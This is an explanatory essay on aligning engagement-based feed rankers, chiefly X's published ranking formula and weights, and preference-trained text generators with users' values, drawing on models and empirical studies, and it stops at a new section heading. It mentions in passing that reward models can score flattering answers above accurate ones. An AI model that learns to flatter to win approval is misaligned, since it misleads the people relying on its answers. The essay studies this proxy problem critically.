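# Aligning Social Media Ranking and Text Generation with Human Values as a Near-Term AI Safety Problem

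## The problem of aligning feeds and text generators

A feed ranker scores the posts a social media user could see and puts them in order. It is a kind of recommender system, a program that picks a few items for a person out of a very large stock, as YouTube, Netflix and shopping sites do with their suggestions. A text generator is a language model that writes text, either in a chat or for publication. Companies tune both on data that is cheap to collect. For rankers this is mostly engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. For text generators much of it is people's approval of sample answers. Researchers who try to align these systems with human values study how well such data reflects what people care about, and what designers could use where it falls short.

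Suppose a woman opens X every morning for the news. She says she wants calm reporting, and the accounts she follows mostly supply it. One day she sees a post by a politician she can't stand and writes an angry reply. X records the reply but not why she wrote it. The scoring formula gives a post a much higher score if she is likely to reply to it, so the next day's feed contains more posts of the sort she tends to answer. She answers a couple of those too, and her feed then contains even less of the calm reporting she said she wanted.

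She is invented, but there is evidence for the pattern. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American X users said they valued with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. People followed accounts that roughly matched their values, with a rank correlation of 0.302 according to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026), but the correlation was −0.150 for posts that the ranker pushed up. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted the user's values, and replies to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Infobae reports that, according to X's documentation, the ranker gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like.

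These correlations are modest. Epstein also told 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the study was observational, meaning the team collected feeds in September and October 2024 without altering them. The researchers explain the pattern as a loop of angry replies and angrier feeds, but they did not test this explanation by switching off the reply signal.

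People at X have largely acknowledged the mechanism, though. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, wrote in a post reproduced in Outlook India's *'We're Currently Not Smart Enough'* that the algorithm treats any interaction with a post as a sign that the user wants more like it, and that X could not yet tell when someone had forwarded a post out of outrage. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". He added that the company had recently boosted that predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If Bier's own figure is right, X's feed has changed somewhat since the study.

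### What she does, what she says she wants, and what is good for her

People who argue about feeds often mean different things by "what users want". Revealed preferences, a term from economics, are what a person appears to want, judging by her behaviour. By that measure, the woman on X wants provocations. Her stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked, for instance, whether she would like to see a particular post. Her stated values are more general principles that she says matter to her, such as caring for others or tradition. Her wellbeing is how good her life or mood is. Researchers usually measure it with survey questions repeated over time. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) quotes a standard one: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"

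What people engage with, what they want and what is good for them often agree. Someone who likes her friends' holiday photos probably wants to see them and isn't harmed by doing so. But on Twitter (now X), behaviour and stated preference diverged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* cites the company's internal tests, in which the engagement-ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer than a newest-first one. When the researchers asked users about individual tweets, users preferred the ranked selection only slightly and were less likely to prefer the political tweets in it.

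An engineer on Netflix's recommender argued against simply asking people what they want, in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. People say they want uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows, the engineer wrote, and few rate anything. The engineer also asked what designers should conclude about customers' true preferences if a service follows their stated ones and more of them cancel. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so on this view a customer who keeps paying is getting what she wants.

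That is a reasonable argument, and it is stronger for a paid service than for one that sells advertising. But *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* complicates it. The study compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. Its discussion section gives the example of a reader who is drawn to a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed political reporting. The results suggest that she would be more likely to read the opinion piece than the reporting if it were recommended, and would enjoy it more. But she would afterwards consider her time less well spent, and would be less willing to pay for the service or return to it. Clicks and subscriptions are both behaviour, yet they can favour different recommendations.

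Stated preferences can also differ from what is good for the person who states them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder. Suppose she asks for dieting videos, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Neither her clicks nor her stated preferences settle whether the platform may refuse her, or whether it must. The effects on other people matter too. A feed of pure entertainment might suit a user but leave her badly informed when she votes, which affects people who don't use the platform.

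*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the idea of revealed preference. People's behaviour reflects impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as their values, and an ordering of their choices doesn't show which of these was involved. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information is "full", and that this can't be worked out from the choices themselves. This seems right. It means that designers who aim at wellbeing have to judge what is good for people, which risks paternalism, but designers who aim at behaviour also make that judgement, just less visibly.

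### The recommender alignment problem

Value alignment here means making a system act on the values of those it serves. The phrase comes from AI safety research, where researchers usually assume one principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell applied the idea to recommenders in 2020 in *What are you optimizing for?*. Their "recommender alignment problem" requires recommendations to fit the goals of three parties: users, the system's designers, and society at large.

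Having three parties instead of one principal changes the problem considerably. The woman on X wants calm news. The company wants her to come back tomorrow and look at advertisements. Her fellow citizens have some interest in whether the feed makes her angrier at half the country. Users also care what other users see, which is why they flag posts as false. The definition lists these parties without ranking them, so it doesn't by itself determine which of two feeds is better aligned when one pleases users and the other serves the public.

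A second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the goal. Engineers cannot put "an informed and contented public" directly into a ranking formula, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. The usual proxy is engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) points out that a company that optimises for engagement without taking a view on values still favours some of them, and suggests that engagement may favour specific, individualistic values.

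### How the research programme began

Vendrov and Nixon wrote their 2019 essay for effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They wanted recommenders to aim at what a user would want if she had more information and more time to think, which differs from what she does and somewhat from what she says she wants. They worked on this mainly because they thought it might help with aligning much more capable AI, a claim that is still disputed. They also tried to estimate the size of the direct problem. By their estimate, people spend roughly 100 million person-years on the large platforms each year. If better alignment made that time even 1% better, people would be losing the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually under current systems. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the final scores he built on such estimates meant anything.

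The essay opened with a list of harms, including addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalization. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence cited for them and found that little of it concerned recommenders. He added that without a clear problem to fix, one can't be sure whether a given change to a feed would help or hurt. According to a note added to the essay in October 2021, the evidence of harm was indeed "quite weak and speculative", but the main argument did not depend on it. The Netflix engineer instead complained of not knowing how anyone would measure a recommender's alignment or tell whether it was improving.

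*What are you optimizing for?* partly answered this by looking at what companies already did. Early recommenders often ranked highest the items a user was most likely to click, which rewarded catchy titles over good content. Yahoo and Facebook, among others, turned to "dwell time", the time a user spends on a page before returning. Later, Facebook and others trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and used them to rank such items lower. Stray and his co-authors found that most such fixes followed the same three steps. Designers notice and name a problem, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking to show less of it.

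They objected that this practice is reactive. Companies fix problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and they fix the ones that designers and their friends happen to notice. A fix can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They proposed measuring alignment better, involving users in the design, building systems that learn values through interaction, and asking people for ratings after some reflection. The paper came out in 2020 under three names. The version by Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) adds Vendrov and Nixon, and a footnote explains that their employer had decided to keep their names off earlier versions.

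In September 2022 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley announced a much larger collaboration, led by Stray, which became the 2023 synthesis with the eating-disorder example. Its authors included academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They merged four earlier lists of values, took the result to a workshop, and ended with about thirty values, including privacy, entertainment, civic engagement and duty. Almost all the workshop's participants worked in the United States, a bias the authors expected and tried to offset with sources from other traditions. They treated the list as a starting point and did not claim it was universal. They said they were interested in what the people who run large recommenders could do now or soon.

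### What "near-term" means

The problem is "near-term" mainly because the systems are already in use, and researchers can measure their effects today with surveys and experiments on real users. In a 2020 essay, Stray called aligning such systems "narrow alignment", as opposed to aligning a future artificial general intelligence, and judged it much easier because designers can watch how a system behaves and correct it.

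Though easier, the problem is still difficult. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, points out that the scale of these systems makes it costly and risky to test remedies on a live platform. And a harm that researchers can measure may turn out to be small or absent. The 2023 synthesis describes the evidence on social media recommendation as mixed for both polarization and adolescent wellbeing, so Shah's doubt from a few years earlier had not been resolved.

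### What rankers and text generators have in common

Edelman and colleagues put engagement-maximising recommenders in the same class as text generators that developers train on human preferences. Although the two look very different to users, both have a learned model, a feedback signal, and optimisation pressure, meaning repeated adjustment of the system to increase that signal. In a feed, the model uses past behaviour to predict how a user will respond to each post, and the feed ranks posts by those predictions. For a text generator, developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the generator towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A feed can therefore rank a provocative post higher because it draws angry replies, and a reward model can score a flattering answer above an accurate one.

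How strongly a ranker selects on a proxy matters as much as how good the proxy is. Suppose posts that draw replies are, on average, slightly more interesting than posts that don't. A ranker that takes twenty posts and drops the ten least likely to draw replies will do little harm. If a ranker instead picks the ten most likely to draw replies out of many thousands, a large share of them may be provocations. The proxy is equally good in both cases, but the second ranker selects only posts with extremely high scores, which is where the proxy fails.

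Feeds and text generators also differ in what they can show people. A ranker can only arrange what other people have written, so it cannot show the woman on X a calm report that nobody posted, whereas a text generator can compose whatever scores well. The signals differ too. She replied in the course of using the site, and no one asked her what her reply meant. A person who compares two answers for a developer has at least answered a question, so approval is closer to a stated preference than engagement is. But the judgement may still be quick, and the person who makes it is often not the one who will later rely on the answer.

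## How a feed is ranked from predicted behaviour

Most major platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who examined Twitter's code in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Most of the detail below comes from X because it has published an unusual amount about its ranker, most recently in August 2026.

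### Gathering candidates

People write far more posts than a large model could score for every user, so X first narrows them down with methods that need less computation. X (2026) describes two main sources of posts in the notes to its code. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches for posts by everyone else. One of its neural networks turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into another list. For each post, Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then returns the posts with the highest totals.

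Past behaviour therefore matters before ranking begins. The angry reply that the woman on X wrote to a politician becomes part of the history Phoenix uses, and can affect which strangers' posts it retrieves for her. A calm report that neither source returns cannot reach her feed, however highly the ranker would have scored it.

X then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the age limit as 48 hours, but the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that the limits differ by source. According to the blog post, a few thousand candidates enter the process, 50 remain after scoring, and the user gets 35.

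### Predicting each action

The scoring model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI released. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, while X's ranker uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely she is to take each of a number of actions when shown a candidate post. The notes from May 2026 list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August version, including how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

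X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system. These are quantities that engineers choose and calculate for a model in advance, and the 2023 ranker had hundreds, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that with the new design Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour his views, because a model that has learned that anger keeps people on the platform will promote angry content anyway. That could happen, but the comment includes no measurements of it, and the older ranker also learned from engagement.

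The model scores every candidate separately because X blocks the connections through which one could affect another's score. This keeps scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them, but it also means that the fifth provocative post in a row gets the same score as it would have got alone. Only rules that X applies later can take the feed as a whole into account.

### Adding up the predictions

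X multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a user's feed has two candidate posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, which she has a 0.20 probability of liking and a 0.01 probability of replying to. Post B is a provocation, which she has a 0.03 probability of liking and a 0.05 probability of replying to. A like has weight 1, a reply has weight w, and the ranking ignores all other actions. If w is 2, A scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22 and B scores 0.03 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.13, so the photo ranks first. If w is 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.53, so the provocation ranks first. The scores are equal when 0.20 + 0.01w = 0.03 + 0.05w, so the provocation ranks first whenever w is above 4.25.

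The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. Even perfect predictions of angry replies can be harmless until someone decides that a likely reply should raise a post's score.

X's published weights have always valued a reply at well over 4.25 likes. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the first set, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. Twitter soon revised these weights, as Landian News reported in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Antipov lists the weights from August 2026.

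| Version | Like | Repost | Reply | Reply relative to like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published, March 2023 | 0.5 | 1 | 27 | 54 |
| Revised, 2023 | 0.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 27 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The weight on replies is now a fifth of what it first was, but their influence on ranking may not have fallen by the same proportion. The model has changed, its predicted probabilities may have changed too, and the formula now includes other actions that signal conversation or sharing. Quoting a post and sending it in a private message each have a weight of 5, and copying its link has a weight of 20.

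Negative actions have much larger weights. In the August version, "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it, so rare actions need large weights to have much effect. The probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. X added a comment to the code to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes.

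Predicted viewing time is a newer part of the formula. Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of it in the 2023 version, because people can't help staring at some things they would never like or share. The 2026 version gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a predicted 25 seconds of viewing adds 0.10 to a post's score, as much as a 0.20 chance of a like.

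### Rules after the sum

X adjusts the scores before it fills the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by people the user follows. X can also lift one little-seen post by a small author to around fifteenth place. It also moves similar posts apart, which gives up some predicted engagement for variety.

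When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between them. (If this is the boost that Nikita Bier put at fifteenfold, it is actually fourfold.) With X's August weights, the friend's photo from the example scores 0.15 without the bonus, below the provocation's 0.265. The bonus raises the photo to 0.30, which puts it first. But the bonus does not favour calm posts over angry ones. It raises any post by a friend that is likely to draw a reply, and would have raised the provocation to 1.015 if a friend had written it.

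A separate system then decides whether X may show a post. If X has labelled a post as spam, malicious or sexual, the system may hide it from strangers but still show it to the author's followers. X reasons that wrongly hiding a post does less harm when the viewer didn't ask to see it. X adds advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that an advertisement doesn't appear beside a post the advertiser would object to.

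### Who sets the weights

Employees set the weights, largely by experiment. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a feed with, say, a reply weight of 10 while others keep the old weight, then compares the groups. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, reports that platforms mainly compare how many people use the service each day and each month, and how many times a day they open it. Twitter gave a similar account of its aims in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, a 2019 post on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The company wrote that people who got a ranked timeline had more conversations and were more likely to come back.

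The feed is therefore optimised in two loops. In the fast one, a computer adjusts the model until it predicts clicks, likes and replies accurately. In the slow one, people adjust the weights and keep the changes that make users come back or stay longer. The reply weight of 10 in the example may have been kept only because users whose feeds used it returned more often, even if nobody believed that replies are good for people.

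The ranking formula uses predictions of immediate actions, though a company might prefer to predict directly whether a user will return next month. Immediate actions are easier to predict. A user's return depends on hundreds of posts and on much besides the feed, and current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes, according to the 2023 synthesis led by CHAI. Companies therefore use retention to judge the formula afterwards. This makes engagement a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for whatever users get out of the service.

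A/B tests also miss some effects. If a higher reply weight leads authors to write more provocative posts, those posts reach both groups of users, so comparing the groups understates the weight's effect. A test that lasts a few weeks also can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

The weights are easy to change. In *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an individual's reading of the older Twitter code, ernests found that X could change each weight without installing new software, and that the reply setting he quotes could take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. Narayanan noticed that the formula wasn't in the 2023 code release. Twitter stored it separately because staff changed it so often, and it had changed once between the release and his article.

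### Facebook and YouTube change the objective

Companies sometimes change the purpose of the formula. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to prompt conversation between friends. Bernstein and colleagues describe the measure as a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. It had the same form as the formula above, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noted the similarity when Twitter published its weights in 2023.

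Bernstein and colleagues, citing press reports from 2021, say the change had the side effect of increasing the spread of misinformation. Facebook wanted more conversation, but it measured this by counting comments and reshares, which false stories also attract. Facebook later tried ranking posts lower if its users judged them "bad for the world", but cancelled this, again according to press reports, because people then used Facebook less. The second case is more telling because Facebook had built users' own judgments into the ranking, then withdrew the change when its usual measure of success fell.

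In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for a long time over those they only clicked on. Like dwell time at Yahoo and Facebook, ranking by watch time rewards clickbait less than ranking by clicks does, but watch time doesn't measure whether people thought the time was well spent.

Formulas can also include predictions of something other than behaviour. Bernstein and colleagues mention models at Facebook, YouTube and elsewhere that predict how people would answer a survey about a post. The platform still adds these predictions to a weighted sum and has to choose their weight.

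### What the public can and cannot check

According to Narayanan, Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, in March 2023. X then let the code go out of date, as Social Media Today noted when the company published a new version in January 2026. Before that release, Musk had promised to repeat it every four weeks, in a post quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but the next major update came in May. It included the formula and a small trained model but not the weights. X added those in August, along with the code it uses to train and run the full ranker.

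X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the platform's rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The company says spammers would use them to avoid detection. Twitter gave a similar reason in 2023 for leaving out most of its code for detecting rule violations. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't check these systems, which can sharply reduce how many people see a post.

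X also supplies artificial data for experiments instead of its users' records. This protects users' privacy, but Narayanan considers data much more important than code, because a ranker learns its patterns from the data. Two companies could therefore run the same code and produce quite different feeds.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk said in July 2026 that he would invite third parties to check this, as TechNews 科技新報 reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Before the August release, outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their success is evidence that the published code works, but not that X's servers use the same code with the same weights.

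Even a complete and honest release would leave the effects of a weight uncertain. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan explains that their audiences did not necessarily grow by as much. A higher score brings a post more viewers, and their reactions change later predictions, so the final gain could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the post and the user. He wrote that only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

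## Why engagement differs from what people value

A ranking formula treats each predicted like, reply or second of viewing as a sign of what the user wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will move it out of her reach. If she had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably be right. The paper assumes that the platform, like the host, wants only to make people happy. The platform can still fail because it has to guess what users want from what they do.

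### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and his co-authors model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. She sees posts one after another. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, a post appeals to her impulsive self and she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay.

Her reflective self gets an average value v from each post, but only for a while. After each post there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. Every post also takes time that she could spend on something else, which costs her W. So while she wants to read, she gains v − W per post, for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that she may be stuck for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

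expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness makes the visit longer and less valuable. If the expected value falls below zero, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She reads five posts on average, and the visit is worth 10 to her. The platform then changes its ranking, and the average visit doubles to ten posts. If the change raised q to 0.9, the visit is worth 20. If it left q at 0.8 and raised p to 0.83, the visit is worth 5. The platform can't tell from the length of visits which of these happened.

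If the platform keeps raising p, her visits lengthen to fifteen posts and become worth nothing to her. If p rises slightly more, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this explains why some people use a platform heavily and then quit "cold turkey".

Appeals to impulse can raise a visit's value in the model, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The visit's value then peaks at about 11.5 when p is about 0.55. It falls to zero when p is about 0.94, even though the visit keeps getting longer as p rises.

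Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per post, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also prove that engagement is a good guide to value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if moreishness p never exceeds 0.1, value v stays within 0.05 of 3, and the best possible visit lasts five posts, a user who gets the most engaging content loses at most about 0.84 out of roughly 10.

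Scrolling feeds fit the model well in that the next post appears unless the user makes an effort to leave. But the model draws posts at random from a fixed pool, whereas a real ranker puts the posts most likely to engage the user first and keeps learning. The model also assumes that the user can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. People with a strong habit may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and the company would then have no sudden departure as a warning. Finally, the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is an ethical judgement that one could dispute.

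Companies also judge changes by retention, which is better evidence of value than time spent because, in the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But retention can miss a large loss of value. In the example, the value of a visit can fall from 10 to just above zero before the user stops coming.

A platform could survey people about how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The difference would indicate how moreish its content was. In the example, she wanted to read five posts but read ten. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this difference, though, because it would also be zero if people never opened the app.

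### What the formula leaves out

A formula can also fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a feed whose true value is the sum of four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The paper represents limited attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of these four quantities add up to no more than 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

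Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with 3 each for revenue and engagement quality and 6.4 each for diversity and wellbeing, for a total true value of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, which it measures, true value rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls. If none of the four can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two, so true value is 14.1. The designers' measure rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

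The loss stops there only because diversity and wellbeing can't fall any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation will bring true value to or below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that each attribute adds to true value and uses up some of a limited resource, and that the system pushes the proxy as far as it will go. Finally, a big enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typically so when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the designers included and whichever algorithm they used.

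Real feeds meet some of these conditions. A provocative post at the top of the screen displaces other content, and no term in X's formula rewards leaving a reader well informed. But some changes involve no trade-off. Removing spam, for example, helps both advertisers and readers. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the losses begin. A ranker can't raise its proxy indefinitely, because it has to choose among posts that people have written. Users can also leave if a feed gets bad enough for them, which limits the harm to users more than the harm to everyone else.

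Companies also revise their formulas, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can prevent the loss. For this to work, the designers must keep replacing the proxy with one built from whatever currently matters most, and the system must not waste resources and must change the world slowly compared with the revisions. But the designers in this proof can see the whole state of the world. Staff who judge a new formula by whether people come back cannot, and may revise it many times without noticing what it leaves out. Another remedy is to forbid the system to alter anything the proxy omits, but then someone has to know what all those things are.

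Some of the omitted harm may fall on public debate. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) presents a model in which people with extreme beliefs are more willing to like and share posts. In this model, giving likes and shares more weight raises engagement but makes what people read more polarized and less accurate. Surveys from Italy and the United States are consistent with this. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, people who relied on the internet for political information became more likely to report extreme positions, compared with people who didn't. Other influences on internet users in those years could also have contributed.

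### What Twitter's ranker selected

These models establish that engagement can differ from what people value, but measuring the gap requires data. Smitha Milli and her co-authors measured it on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the ranker would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the person about every post.

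The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological posts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 |
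| Author's hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The ranker left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The team had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since contented users should be more likely to return. The ranker seems to have favoured posts that stirred any of these emotions, though among political posts it favoured angry ones by far the most.

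When GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the posts, the results were in the same direction. But the study covered only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey; 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey. Participants also reported their opinion of the other political side immediately after reading each post, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

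The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts by whether the person wanted to see more like it (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, −1 for no) and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the one Twitter's ranker had chosen.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer posts by the other side and fewer posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading Twitter's selection. Ranking by what people ask for could therefore spare them hostility without making them any fairer to their opponents. The result might differ with more posts to choose from, since half of these twenty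 came from the engagement ranker and few may have been civil posts by opponents. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Milli's team asked people about particular posts, whereas Epstein and colleagues compared each person's ordering of nineteen general values with the values that X's ranker promoted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical, and −1 that they were opposite. The overall correlation was −0.150, but it differed greatly between the parties.

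| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Democrats and Republicans chose to follow accounts that matched their values about equally well, so the gap arose after that choice. In a second, preregistered study, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The poor match for Democrats therefore looks fairly reliable, while the true figure for Republicans could be close to zero.

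The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the loop of angry replies is stronger for Democrats, but their record of people's own engagement covers one day and only 961 events from 149 people. About 65 of those events were replies, which is very few for a comparison between parties. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

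Another possible explanation is that the ranker favored the same values for all users. Among posts from followed accounts, it tended to promote those that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote those that expressed caring and concern for everyone. If it did this for all users, the feed would probably suit Republicans better regardless of which posts they replied to. Epstein told 404 Media that X might carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, but said he didn't want to speculate.

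Nikita Bier's reply to the study doesn't contradict its findings, because he dated X's change to the reply predictor to July 2026, almost two years after the researchers collected the feeds. His figure for the drop in ragebait is unverified. He gave no data and did not explain how X decides what counts as ragebait, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. His admission that X had known about the effect of angry replies is better evidence, since he had little reason to invent it.

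### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce use. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested this in the summer of 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks, their browser extension filtered what a randomly chosen group of the users saw, hiding posts and comments that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

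On Facebook, this group spent about 9% less time per day and clicked on fewer ads. The effects on Twitter and YouTube were weaker, and an index of all kinds of engagement across the three platforms fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. They spent some of the lost time on other platforms instead, such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

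If users' reactions and their feeds formed a loop, the ranker should gradually have selected fewer toxic posts for this group, because people can't reply to posts they don't see. But it selected as many as before. Six weeks may have been too short, or these rankers may have relied mainly on other signals, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that a feed quickly adapts to one person's anger.

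The researchers also tested whether people were better off without the toxic posts. In a separate survey, they showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity, then asked how much money each would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who found the posts unpleasant should ask for more. More toxic posts made people 18% more likely to click through to the comments, but the effect on the amount they asked for was mixed, with some toxic posts lowering welfare. Clicks were therefore a poor guide to how people valued the posts. The result also gives little reason to think readers would benefit if platforms hid every rude comment.

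### Do people simply choose this content?

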